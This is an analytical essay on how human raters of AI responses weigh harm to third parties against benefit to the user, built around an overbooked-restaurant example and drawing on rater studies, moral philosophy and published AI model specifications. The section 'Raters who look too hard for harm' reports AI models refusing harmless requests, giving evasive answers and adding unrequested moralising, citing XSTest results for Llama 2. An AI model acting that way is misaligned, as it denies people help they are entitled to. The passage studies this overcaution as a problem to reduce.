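All these studies assume that a rating records what the rater thinks. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that some ratings don't reflect any settled opinion. They distinguish four kinds of response:

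- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to give one.
- A constructed preference is one that the rater puts together on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind.
- A measurement artefact comes from a problem with the task, such as a rater who misreads a response.
- A genuine preference reflects the rater's real values or tastes, and usually stays the same over time and across different wordings.

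To test for non-attitudes, researchers searched PRISM for people who had scored exactly the same exchange more than once. In 44 cases, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person gave the same greeting and polite reply scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These counts describe only the inconsistent cases, not ratings in general. Non-attitudes occurred with generic content such as greetings, while most of the inconsistencies about values were constructed preferences.

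In a second dataset, described in *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts that meant the same thing in different words were used to test the effect of wording. In 16.7% of cases, a rater's scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

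Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Their detailed results also show a 13.19-point gap in the average between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half. Their abstract presents this gap as how much removing inconsistent raters shifts the average, but removing the less consistent half would raise the average by only about 6.6 points.

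The direction of the gap matters more than its size because the less consistent raters judged prompts to be less harmful, so their inconsistency wouldn't simply cancel out as random error would. This may be because someone who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The result therefore doesn't prove that unsettled opinions make people more tolerant of harm, or that the stricter raters are right.

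Judgements about unfamiliar harm to third parties may well be constructed preferences. Most people have a view on theft, but few have ever considered whether it is wrong to book five restaurants and cancel four. A rater who has to decide within a minute or so will use whatever comes to mind, and may choose differently if they happen to think of the other diners. λ would then depend partly on the wording of the responses, instead of being a fixed trait of the rater.

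*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that respondents who described how AI should behave only occasionally acknowledged, unprompted, that users' wishes might differ from the "greater good". In PluriHarms, raters gave higher harm scores to prompts involving crime or harm to children, and lower scores to prompts involving social or psychological harm, other things being equal. Li and colleagues conclude that people weigh immediate, tangible dangers more heavily than abstract or institutional ones. An evening's lost bookings would probably be among the less alarming harms. But the raters judged prompts, not responses, and the analysis did not include the number of victims.

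Changing what raters have in mind can change how much harm they see. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), 60 people prompted to draw on their own experience gave an average harm rating of 3.12 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.78 among 44 people who weren't. Harm ratings did not rise for one category of material. The prompting also changed which groups people thought the material targeted, and it increased disagreement.

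Raters can also take harm to other people seriously when asked about it directly. *Just a strange pic* (2025) asked people to rate AI-generated images separately for harm to themselves and harm to others. About 79% gave higher average scores for harm to others, and only 11% gave higher scores for harm to themselves. This is evidence that raters aren't generally indifferent to third parties. But they didn't have to weigh that harm against a benefit to a user, as they would when choosing between two responses.

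### An experiment that would measure the discount

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which researchers vary how many third parties a response affects, or whether they are identified, and people then judge which response is better. Such an experiment could estimate λ directly.

Raters would compare pairs of responses to everyday requests. In each pair, response A would serve the user better but impose a cost on other people, and a short note would state the amounts. The researchers would vary three features of the cost:

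- Each affected person loses $1 or $10.
- The response affects one person, ten people or 100 people.
- The affected people are already determined, or they aren't yet. For example, the user has either chosen the restaurants or still has to choose them. As in Small and Loewenstein's experiments, the rater would learn nothing else about them.

This gives 12 versions. Half of the raters would choose the response that is "more helpful to the user", and the other half the one that is "better overall". Within each version, the user's gain would range from a small fraction of the total cost to more than the total. The researchers could then find the gain at which raters split evenly between A and B, and divide it by the total cost to get λ. If ten people lose $10 each and raters split evenly when the user gains $30, λ is 30/100, or 0.3.

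Comparing λ across versions would show why raters give a harm less weight. The table lists what the researchers would find for three hypothetical kinds of rater answering the "better overall" question.

| Cost to third parties | Rater counts a tenth of every cost | Rater counts a group as the square root of its size | Rater ignores losses of $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person loses $10 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
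| Ten people lose $1 each | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Ten people lose $10 each | 0.1 | 0.32 | 1 |
| 100 people lose $1 each | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The second kind of rater treats 100 people as if they were ten, so λ falls as the group grows. For the third kind, λ depends only on the size of each loss. If identification matters, λ will be higher when it is already determined who will be affected. Raters asked only about helpfulness to the user should have a λ of about zero in every version.

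Another group should see the same pairs without the notes, to test whether raters think of the harms to others unprompted. Researchers should also mix in pairs in which neither response affects anyone outside the conversation, to make the study's purpose less obvious, and show some pairs again days later or in different words. If λ changes a lot between repetitions, raters are probably making up their judgements on the spot.

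Asking raters to choose between responses should work better than asking them to score the harm in each one separately. In *DisaBench* (2026), a study of harms to disabled people, four raters ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order, although their median scores ranged from 2 to 4.

The experiment would be large but affordable for an AI company. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 75% of raters choosing A, researchers would need about 1,250 choices for each version. With 12 versions and two questions, they would need 30,000 choices, or 50 each from 600 people. They would need somewhat more because choices by the same person are not independent, and more again for the group without notes. Some participants should be users rating answers to their own requests, because the clearest signs so far of favouring the user come from users rather than hired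 raters.

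## Is it a mistake to put the user first?

If raters give third parties a weight (λ) of 0.3, that is a mistake only by some standard for what λ should be, and philosophers have proposed several. Under impartial ethics, equal harms count equally, whoever suffers them. Under professional ethics, a lawyer or doctor may favour the person they serve, within limits. A third tradition leaves small harms to laws, prices and rules, so that individuals can go about their own business.

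### Counting every cost equally

Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian philosopher, wrote in *The Methods of Ethics* that no person's good matters more than another's from "the point of view of the Universe". On this view, a restaurant owner's $10 loss on an empty table counts as much as a $10 loss to the user, even if the owner isn't in the conversation, so λ should be 1. A rater should then choose response B, because response A, the advice to book five tables, gains the user $20 but costs others $60.

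In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi proposed testing such choices by imagining that you have an equal chance of being anyone affected. Here that means any of 25 parties: the user, the four restaurants and the twenty other diners. Choosing A over B would lose you $1.60 on average, the net loss of $40 divided by 25. People also change places in real life, and this week's user may be looking for a table next week.

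An impartial rater doesn't count every loss to an outsider against a response. If the user books the last free table, another diner loses it, but the user's gain roughly cancels that loss. The problem with A is that four tables may stay empty, which benefits no one.

The philosopher Bernard Williams objected that impartial morality leaves too little room for loyalty. He thought that a man who can save only one of two people, one of them his wife, should simply save her, and that he has "one thought too many" if he first works out that morality permits it. Many defenders of impartiality answer that it should govern the choice of rules and roles, not every act. If people get much better help from advisers who take their side, and outsiders lose less than the users gain, then an impartial person would want such advisers to exist. A rater could then properly use a λ below 1 when rating a single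 response.

Williams's example doesn't apply well to an assistant, because an assistant has no marriage or friendship with the user. The case for favouring the user has to come from the assistant's role.

### An adviser who takes sides

Charles Fried made the best-known case for such a role in "The Lawyer as Friend" (1976). He described a lawyer as a friend for a special purpose, who may put a client's interests ahead of everyone else's. People have rights they cannot use without expert help, and they won't get that help from someone who is also weighing the other side's interests. The same could apply to a tenant who asks an AI assistant how to answer a landlord's lawyer.

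Professional rules limit how far a client's interests can come first. American lawyers may not help a client commit fraud, and they may break a confidence to prevent someone's death or serious injury. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's Supreme Court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. These limits depend on how grave or unlawful the harm is, and a lawyer doesn't have to consider the total of many small losses to strangers. But some professions do consider harms spread across many people. Each course of antibiotics helps resistant bacteria spread, so under prescribing guidelines, doctors shouldn't give them to patients who won't benefit.

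Richard Wasserstrom had raised the main objection a year before Fried's article. His objection was that a professional role can make it seem acceptable to ignore harm that anyone else would have to consider. He thought ignoring such harm was easiest to defend in criminal trials, where the accused faces the power of the state. A trial also has an opposing lawyer and a judge, and the diners have neither. They might have their own assistants, but that could make things worse. If every assistant advised five bookings, nobody would be surer of a table, and restaurants would face cancellations from all their customers.

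### Leaving it to deposits and rules

John Rawls argued for a division of labour in which institutions keep the overall system fair, and individuals can then pursue their own aims without working out how each decision affects everyone else. In the restaurant case, the institutions are contract law, booking sites and the restaurants' own policies. If each restaurant kept a $10 deposit from anyone who cancelled, response A would cost the user $40 for a benefit of $20. The user would drop the plan without any moral advice from the assistant.

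A deposit also relies on better information, because the restaurant knows how hard it is to refill a table on a Saturday, while a rater can only guess. If the deposit covers the loss, a rater who marks A down for the restaurant's sake counts a cost the user has already paid.

However, institutions neglect some costs, and Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why these are often spread across many people. Four restaurants losing $10 each can introduce deposits, but twenty diners losing $1 each have no reason to organise, and most don't know they have lost anything. Rules also lag behind technology. A limit on bookings may seem unnecessary while people make each one themselves, but an AI agent could make fifty in a few minutes.

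So the division of labour supports ignoring harms only where some rule or price already handles them, which doesn't justify a low λ across the board.

### Harms too small to notice

A dollar is so little that a rater may feel no diner has a real complaint. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the standard argument against this thought. A thousand torturers each have one victim, attached to a machine, and turn its switch a thousand times. No single turn makes a difference the victim can feel, but by the end the pain is severe. Each torturer then instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer just as much, though no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit concluded that each torturer still acts wrongly, because their acts together cause the suffering.

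Some philosophers deny that many small losses can outweigh one large one. T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician, Jones, who is getting painful electric shocks at a television station during a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks we should interrupt the broadcast to rescue Jones, however many millions are watching. But that principle protects people with a great deal at stake, and the user stands to lose only $20. The four restaurants lose $40, even without counting the diners' dollars, and those amounts are similar enough that most philosophers who share Scanlon's view would allow us to add them up.

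A cancellation can have an expected cost to a restaurant even if most cancellations make no difference. In "Do I Make a Difference?" (2011), Shelly Kagan answers the excuse that one more purchase makes no difference with the example of a butcher who orders chickens in batches of 25. Most customers who buy a chicken don't change the number ordered, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more, so each purchase leads on average to one more chicken. Similarly, suppose a restaurant loses nothing from most cancellations, but every twentieth one leads it to close a section for the night at a cost of $200. The expected cost of a cancellation is then $200/20, or $10.

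Julia Nefsky replied to Kagan in 2011 that some harms have no trigger point. If the torturers' victim goes gradually from comfort to agony, there may be no single turn of the switch that makes things worse. In that case, we can't calculate the expected harm of a turn by multiplying a large harm by the chance of triggering it. Mark Budolfson, also replying to Kagan, has argued that businesses keep some slack, so a single purchase may be very unlikely to change anything and its expected effect can be far below the average. Restaurants that expect cancellations and overbook may have this kind of slack. If the expected cost to everyone else fell below $20, even a fully impartial rater would choose A. That would correct the estimate of the harm but leave λ unchanged.

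Budolfson's reply is more helpful to a single user than to a developer, because the user decides about one Saturday while the developer decides what an assistant will tell everyone who asks. If 100,000 users follow the advice, they will cancel 400,000 bookings, and slack that absorbs one cancellation will not absorb 400,000.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude gives it a role with limits and asks it to weigh harm within that role. Anthropic compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but follows the safety codes that protect other people. When a request might hurt someone, Claude should consider how likely, severe and reversible the harm would be, and how many people it would affect. It should treat harm it causes directly as worse than harm a user freely chooses to do with its help. Anthropic also asks Claude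 to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the best policy for all of them. A developer would have to think about the 400,000 cancellations in the same way. The constitution doesn't specify how much benefit to a user would outweigh a given harm to a stranger.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, has relied more on fixed limits. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) aimed to prevent "serious harm to users or others" and told models to obey users and developers except in specific categories of request. The rules that nobody could override mostly concerned catastrophic risks, direct physical harm, breaking the law and undermining the order of authority among instructions, none of which covers surplus restaurant bookings.

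OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". Its reason is that if models obeyed only the instructions OpenAI thought good for society, the company would be settling moral questions for a vast number of people. In one example from the Spec, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved answer supplies the plan, and an answer that first raises ethical questions breaks the rules. Tobacco kills millions of people a year, and OpenAI is in effect leaving it to tobacco law and taxes to limit that harm.

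OpenAI reorganised the Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimising harm now includes considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. Care includes paying attention to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social norms. Both values could apply to the restaurants. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most of the rules are still defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

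The new edition also loosens one safeguard for outsiders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, points out that users can now explicitly override the rule on controlling side effects, which nobody could override before. This matters when an assistant makes the bookings itself rather than only advising on them. According to an AI model Mowshowitz consulted, the change would make no practical difference because users could already do much the same.

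A rater applying OpenAI's text would have little reason to mark down response A, unless diners generally consider multiple bookings bad manners. One applying Anthropic's text would have to weigh the user's gain against four small losses and twenty tiny ones, and could defend either choice. Neither text supports setting λ to zero for serious harm.

### When may a developer correct its raters?

A developer that has settled on a standard still needs a justification for changing what its raters said. Coyne says the justification depends on the raters' role, which could be to extend the designers' judgement, supply evidence or exercise authority.

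If raters extend the designers' judgement, a rating is wrong only when it differs from what the designers would have said, and they have no reason to keep one they disagree with. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this category, because its researchers wrote that they were training the model towards their own preferences and screened out many candidate raters who disagreed with them. A developer that wants λ to be 1 can correct a rater who uses 0.3, and a developer that wants the user put first can correct a rater who counts the restaurants in full.

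Raters who supply evidence can be wrong in a more ordinary sense, depending on what the evidence is about. If they guess too low on how many diners miss out on a table, a developer with booking records can correct them. Whether people consider multiple bookings rude is a fact about the community, so the developer has to compare the raters with the public. Suppose raters count 30% of the harm to strangers. If the public would count 60%, the ratings are a poor sample and the developer can adjust them. If the public would also count 30%, the ratings are accurate, and a developer that raised λ to 1 could no longer describe the result as what people think.

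Raters with authority resemble what Coyne calls a "mini-legislature". Their choices bind the developer because of who the raters are, whether or not they are right. If they decide that an assistant may count harm to strangers at 30%, a developer who changes the figure overrules the people it consulted. The raters' discretion has limits, because a verdict about harm must still reflect a reasonable view of what harm is. A developer could also give them the list of harms before they decide, which would inform them without overruling them.

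Few raters have this kind of authority. Coyne argues that raters have it only if they are a random or representative group of the public and the developer agrees to accept their decisions. The 40 or so contractors who rated responses for InstructGPT were neither representative nor free of the company's control. If a company selects raters for agreeing with it and then presents their ratings as the public's decision, it shifts responsibility for the results onto people who never had the power to decide. Coyne relates this to what other philosophers call "agency laundering".

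Coyne recommends splitting a rating into separate questions and choosing the raters' role for each. In the restaurant case, the size of the loss is a question of evidence. It is harder to say what role raters have in setting λ, the weight of that loss against the user's benefit. Coyne says that when reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter, raters can't be supplying evidence, so they must be either extending the designers' judgement or exercising authority. Sidgwick would have disagreed, because he thought λ has a correct value, and a developer who agrees with him can treat a low λ as a mistake like any other.

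For everyone else, the choice is between the company's judgement and the public's. Coyne thinks a company has a strong claim to decide matters such as its assistant's tone, because the product and the reputation are its own. That claim is weaker when the harm falls on people who don't use the product. But if the company decides, it is clear whom to blame for the harm. Rating helpfulness and harm separately doesn't avoid the choice either, because somebody still has to set λ, the weight given to the harm rating against the helpfulness rating.

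### Raters who look too hard for harm

A developer that tells raters to look for distant harm may get an assistant that refuses harmless requests or lectures people. Almost any useful answer could conceivably harm someone, while a refusal hurts the user, whom the new instruction doesn't mention. Suppose response B, the single booking and the waiting list, is worth $15 more to the user than a refusal. A rater who has been looking for victims puts the loss to people further down the waiting list at $20, forgetting that somebody gets the table in any case. Even with λ at exactly 1, the rater prefers the refusal by $5.

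Anthropic has seen raters reward this kind of caution. *Constitutional AI* (2022) reports that an earlier assistant often answered sensitive questions evasively, and sometimes stayed evasive for the rest of the conversation. The researchers attributed this to crowd workers rewarding evasive answers to harmful requests. Those workers were judging answers to openly harmful requests, though, not answers that might do small harms to strangers.

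Röttger and colleagues measured refusals in *XSTest* (2023) using 250 safe requests, some of which sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a program). Meta's Llama 2 refused more than a third of the 250 outright, but far fewer once the researchers removed its standard instructions, which stressed safety. This suggests that telling a model to watch for harm can make it overcautious, but it doesn't show how raters would respond to a similar instruction. Chatbot Arena users, who rate without such an instruction, marked refusals down heavily, even when the request was toxic.

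Anthropic and OpenAI both warn against overcaution. Anthropic's constitution treats an unhelpful answer as a real downside, and lists needless caveats and unrequested moralising among the faults Claude should avoid. OpenAI's new Model Spec, as quoted by Mowshowitz, warns that a model that privately decides what someone really wants risks "paternalism or worse". The model may still point out "overlooked consequences" and help the user reconsider. OpenAI's example is a user who might regret sending an angry email. A delay would also benefit the recipient, but the reason OpenAI gives is the user's regret.

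A lecture may not help the people it is about. If an assistant advises a user to book five tables and adds a paragraph on courtesy, and the user still books all five, the restaurants lose as much as they would have without the paragraph. A short suggestion to cancel the spare bookings by Thursday would help the restaurants more, because they would have two days to refill the tables.

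## Can instructions to raters correct the discount?

The simplest way to get raters to count other people's losses is to ask them to, and instructions can affect what an assistant learns. OpenAI told the InstructGPT raters to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect this is partly why the model hedged even on simple questions, such as what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin. Anthropic told its crowd workers that "lying isn't helpful", and Bai and colleagues think this made their models somewhat more honest. But the same workers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work, and the researchers hadn't expected them to check many facts. An instruction to count harm to strangers has the same weakness, because raters can follow it only if they know about the harm.

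### What companies have told raters

For InstructGPT's final evaluation, in which harmlessness took priority over helpfulness, OpenAI gave raters a broad definition of harm, but it probably didn't cover the restaurants. It defined harm to people as physical, psychological or social, and the only institutions it covered were those "necessary to human wellbeing". An evening's lost income doesn't clearly fit either category. The examples were about insults, violence, unrequested sexual content, bad advice and illegal activity.

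OpenAI also told raters how to compare responses that were about equally helpful but harmful in different ways. Raters were to give the lower rank to the response more likely to harm "an end user", and the guidelines described end users as the people "most impacted by the task in the real world". The user is often the person most affected, but not when the user gets a table and other people are harmed.

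Earlier in the project, raters marked whether each response was "potentially harmful". OpenAI dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the response. Raters instead answered narrower questions, such as whether a response contained violent content or denigrated a protected group. They could answer these from the text alone, so the questions missed harms that depend on what the user does next.

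Anthropic gave its crowd workers much less guidance. Bai and colleagues largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping a variety of views would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. The workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but OpenAI had selected them partly for agreeing with its researchers, so its longer instructions may not explain the difference.

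Companies rarely publish their current instructions to raters. Futurism describes leaked guidelines from Surge AI, a firm whose contractors have helped train Anthropic's Claude. The guidelines told workers that a chatbot should refuse to write an essay accusing gay people of pushing an "agenda", but could tell a joke about gay people that didn't insult them or put them at risk. The guidelines therefore considered people outside the conversation as members of a protected group, but not as strangers who might each lose a little money.

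Rating criteria in recent academic studies don't cover such losses either. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues had people in the United States and Germany rate responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, all meant to capture how responses affect users. A prompt in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) for choosing the more harmful of two responses covers discrimination, dangerous or illegal acts and careless advice, none of which includes booking five tables.

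OpenAI's Model Spec may also influence raters. When OpenAI published the first edition in 2024, it said it intended to use it as guidelines for the people who create its training data. The October 2025 edition gives requests for help with self-harm or violence as examples of harmful instructions. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an update on August 18, 2026 that mainly concerned teenagers, false premises and the model's own limits, not people outside the conversation. OpenAI has since adopted the five values described in the previous section. They include minimising harm, which would give raters more reason to consider the restaurants.

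### Warning raters about the bias

A developer could tell raters that people tend to neglect distant or numerous victims. Small and colleagues taught donors a similar lesson, which reduced donations to the girl without increasing those to the statistical victims. The later replication found no gap between the two for a lesson to correct. Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll (2024), in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, describe a similar result from 2022. Encouraging careful thought made people more sensitive to numbers because they gave less to a single child, not more to a group.

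In a rating task, the person the rater knows about is the user, so if a warning had the same effect there, raters would care less about the user and no more about the diners. Suppose a rater who counts a tenth of strangers' costs starts to count only half of the user's $20 benefit. Response A, the five bookings, still comes out ahead by $4 ($10 of benefit minus $6 of strangers' costs). Counting less of the user's benefit would also make ratings worse for the many requests that affect nobody else.

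### Putting the options side by side

In Kogut and Ritov's experiments, a single identified child attracted more help than an identified group only when people saw one appeal at a time. People who could choose between the two tended to prefer the group. Moche and colleagues report that later research has also found that people usually want to help the larger number when they see both options.

Raters don't get this advantage from comparing two responses, because both are advice for the same user, and the diners who lose a table under response A don't appear in either. To create the kind of comparison Kogut and Ritov studied, a developer would have to show the user's gain next to the other people's losses, or show the same request twice, once with four restaurants affected and once with 40.

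Even then, raters might not become more impartial. Jenni and Loewenstein's participants still preferred to save 25 lives at one road interchange when they could see that a national programme would save just as many. Erlandsson's participants favoured Americans over Poles only when they saw the two projects together. A direct comparison makes any difference between the options easier to notice, including those a developer would want raters to ignore.

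### Asking about one person first

In 2013, Christopher Hsee and colleagues proposed a method called unit asking. Before deciding how much to give to a group, donors say how much they would give to one member of it. After naming an amount for one child, people may feel it inconsistent to offer the same amount for 20.

Moche and colleagues tested this in online studies of Americans. In most of them, participants imagined that a kindergarten was asking for money to buy Christmas presents for children from poor families. The table shows the average amount people said they would give to the whole group.

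| Appeal | Asked only about the whole group | Asked about one child first |
|---|---|---|
| Presents for 20 children (984 people) | $47 | $90 |
| Presents for 20 children (1,194 people) | $55 | $106 |
| Treatment for 20 children with cancer (1,632 people) | $42 | $79 |

Another study, with 1,979 people, varied the number of children. Without unit asking, people offered $39 for 20 children and $75 for 200, about 1.9 times as much money for ten times as many children. With unit asking, they offered $63 and $204, about 3.2 times as much.

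Moche and colleagues conclude that people who weren't asked about a smaller unit first were insensitive to the number of children, because the difference between $39 and $75 wasn't statistically significant. But their test used the variation across all the groups, and a few very large offers in the unit-asking groups had inflated it. When only the $39 and $75 groups are compared, with about 495 people in each, the averages are nearly four standard errors apart. So people responded to the number of children even without unit asking, and unit asking increased that response. The same large offers make the $204 figure imprecise, with a margin of error of about $80.

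The amounts also depended on the starting question. Participants in this study who first considered five children offered an average of $174 for the whole group, compared with $93 for those who first considered one child. Part of the effect may therefore be anchoring, the tendency of a first number to pull later ones towards it. A developer could raise or lower the ratings by choosing whether raters first consider a diner who loses $1 or a restaurant that loses $10.

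All these donations were hypothetical, but Hsee and colleagues also found the effect in a field experiment with real money. Nobody appears to have tested unit asking on raters of AI responses, but it addresses the right problem because it makes people consider one person's loss and then multiply it. A developer probably wouldn't need to add names and faces. Moche and colleagues tried photographs, personal stories and exercises in picturing the child, and none increased donations. In the cancer study, a letter from the parents of a girl who had died reduced donations from $71 to $56.

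### Choosing without knowing who you will be

John Rawls proposed that people should choose the principles of a fair society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what place they will have in it. Laura Weidinger and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind applied this idea to AI in five studies with 2,508 people. In one version, participants played a game in which four players harvested trees, some from much richer land than others. Participants chose the principle an AI assistant would follow, either maximising the group's total harvest or helping the worst-off player. Those who didn't yet know which land they would have chose to help the worst-off more often than those who did know. They were also more likely to keep their choice after learning their position, even if changing it would have benefited them.

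A user who stands to gain a table could be asked to rate the advice from behind a veil of ignorance, imagining that they might be any of the people it affects. The benefit is less obvious for hired raters, who already have no personal stake. The instruction could also lead raters to favour the worst-off person instead of counting everyone's losses. In the Munich game, students who favoured the poorest player gave the receiver almost as much when 40 people paid as when one did. If the user were poor and the other diners well off, a rater could disregard the diners' losses altogether.

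A version with explicit odds, like Harsanyi's test, looks more useful. Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman (2019) asked people what they would want if they had an equal chance of being anyone affected by a decision. Afterwards, people more often chose the option that helped more people, including when deciding which of two charities would receive a real donation.

A rater who follows this instruction and picks the best average outcome gives strangers full weight (λ = 1), so the instruction isn't neutral. A developer could use it if it considers full weight the right standard, but should not use it to find out how much weight people give to strangers.

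### Stating the number and the total

A short note could give raters the number of people a response affects, what each of them loses and the total loss. This would help raters who had not thought of the other diners, and it would remove much of the guesswork that led OpenAI to abandon its question about potential harm.

Instructions might do little for raters who are insensitive to the size of a group. The students in the Munich game could see the payers' losses and still gave the receiver as much when 40 people paid as when three did. But nothing on their screens showed the total loss next to the receiver's gain. Raters could see that comparison in a note that puts "$60 lost by others" next to "$20 gained by the user".

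How the note presents the numbers could also matter. Deciders in Munich took much more from the group when each payer lost only a tenth of a token, so a note that lists the loss as "$1 each" without a total could lead raters to dismiss it. Erlandsson's participants valued treating six patients much less when the six were part of a hundred, so describing the restaurants as "four of the city's 3,000" could make their losses seem trivial.

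### Wording, scales and discarded answers

Small changes to a rating task can alter both the ratings and the models trained on them. Christoph Kern, Stephanie Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned people to one of five versions of a form for labelling tweets as hateful or offensive. The share of tweets that people labelled as hateful or offensive differed considerably between versions, and so did the predictions of models trained on the labels.

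A study by Maarten Sap, Dallas Card and colleagues (2019) is a closer precedent for a note about third parties. Raters were less likely to call a tweet offensive when told that it was probably in African American English, so one line of context about an absent person changed their judgement.

Raters may also understand the same word differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" could mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Checking whether each rater is consistent won't reveal this, because raters can apply their own meanings consistently. "Harm to others" is at least as ambiguous. Some raters might think it covers only injuries and crimes, so an instruction should say whether lost money and wasted time count.

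The rating scale affects how much of a rater's judgement the data preserve. Ali and colleagues trained seven models on people's toxicity ratings in three formats. Training on five-point ratings lowered the models' toxicity scores by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for three-point ratings and 0.198 for two-point ratings. However, all the participants had used the five-point scale, and the researchers created the other formats afterwards by merging or dropping answers. The experiment therefore shows what a developer loses by simplifying ratings, but it doesn't test how people would have answered on a shorter scale.

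How the researchers handled disagreement made a bigger difference. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, following the majority by 0.158, and using only unanimous ratings by 0.039. Raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the responses, so requiring unanimity left much less data, which could explain part of the smaller reduction. If only a few raters notice a harm to outsiders, a majority vote would discard their objection.

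Some developers also discard weak preferences. Bai and colleagues left out comparisons in which the crowd worker had chosen the weakest available preference. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on pairs that participants had rated "much better" or "much worse", because people often changed their minds about slight preferences. This is a sensible way to reduce noise, but a rater who likes both answers and marks A down a little for the sake of the restaurants would probably call B "slightly better", and the developer would discard that judgement.

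### The restaurant case with a note

The most promising instruction combines a note about the costs with a form of unit asking. A rater would read the request and both responses, followed by something like this:

> Compared with response B, response A would probably have these effects:
>
> - The user gains about $20.
> - Four restaurants lose about $10 each, or $40 in total.
> - Twenty other diners lose about $1 each, or $20 in total.
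> - Together, people other than the user lose about $60.
>
> How much would the user have to gain to justify one restaurant losing $10?
>
> How much would the user have to gain to justify all these losses?
>
> Considering everyone affected, which response is better?

A rater who answers $5 and $30 is counting half of other people's costs both times. Since the user gains only $20, that rater should choose B. A rater who answers $5 and $8 has added very little for the other 23 parties and will probably choose A. With an ordinary comparison, the developer would see only that the rater chose A and couldn't tell whether the rater had neglected the size of the group.

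Unit asking depends on people's wish to be consistent. The questions ask for amounts because, if raters chose between two responses instead, that wish could work against the other diners. If raters first had to say which response would be better with only one restaurant affected, most would choose A, and some might then choose A again to be consistent.

The note can remind raters of harm to strangers, but it doesn't give them a reason to care about it. Under the assumptions used earlier, a rater who hadn't thought of the harm would choose A 88% of the time. Once the note mentions it, that figure falls to 27% if the rater gives strangers half of full weight, but only to 80% if the rater gives them a tenth.

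### Knowledge, time and pay

Somebody has to estimate the costs shown to raters, and the estimates could be wrong. If restaurants refill most of their tables and lose only $3 each, and the diners lose 25 cents each, the total cost to others is $17 instead of $60. Response A is then better even if harm to strangers is counted in full, and the note would lead careful raters to the wrong answer. The note also needs to list benefits to other people, or raters may start to favour the needless refusals described earlier.

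If reading the note and answering its questions added one minute to each comparison, 100,000 comparisons would take about 1,670 extra hours, or roughly $33,000 at $20 an hour. A large AI company could afford that, and the cost would be much lower if only one request in twenty needed a note. Writing the notes could cost more than reading them, because each response to a request might affect different people, and an InstructGPT rater ranked up to nine responses per request.

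The form of payment matters too, because a rater paid for each comparison earns less by stopping to think about the diners. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage very high-quality work on a platform where they could pay by the hour than on one that paid per task, but the workers paid per task were much faster and produced about 80% of the data.

Instructions also don't reach users who give the advice a thumbs-up. Few of them would fill in a form about the restaurants' losses before clicking, and those who did would still be deciding whether to give up a table they wanted for themselves.

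## Can separate harmlessness labels catch what helpfulness ratings miss?

A rater who gives a single verdict on response A, the advice to book five tables, has to weigh the user's gain against other people's losses, and the developer sees only the result. A harmlessness label is a separate judgement of whether a response is harmful, or how harmful it is. With separate labels, a rater could record that A is both more helpful and more harmful than response B, and leave the weighing to the developer.

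Separate questions are also easier to answer. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A full answer is more helpful in the narrow sense and a refusal is safer, so a rater who can state only one preference has to weigh helpfulness against safety. The study's raters agreed with one another 69% of the time about helpfulness and 67% about safety, but only 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

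### Three ways to combine the judgements

The simplest method is to train on both kinds of data together, which Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, described earlier, allows. Its raters judged helpfulness in some conversations and harm in others, so the developer sets the balance between the two by choosing how much of each to include. A request for a restaurant table would probably be among the helpfulness conversations, where nobody judged harm.

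A second method trains two models and subtracts one score from the other:

$$S(x,y) = R(x,y) - \nu\, C(x,y)$$

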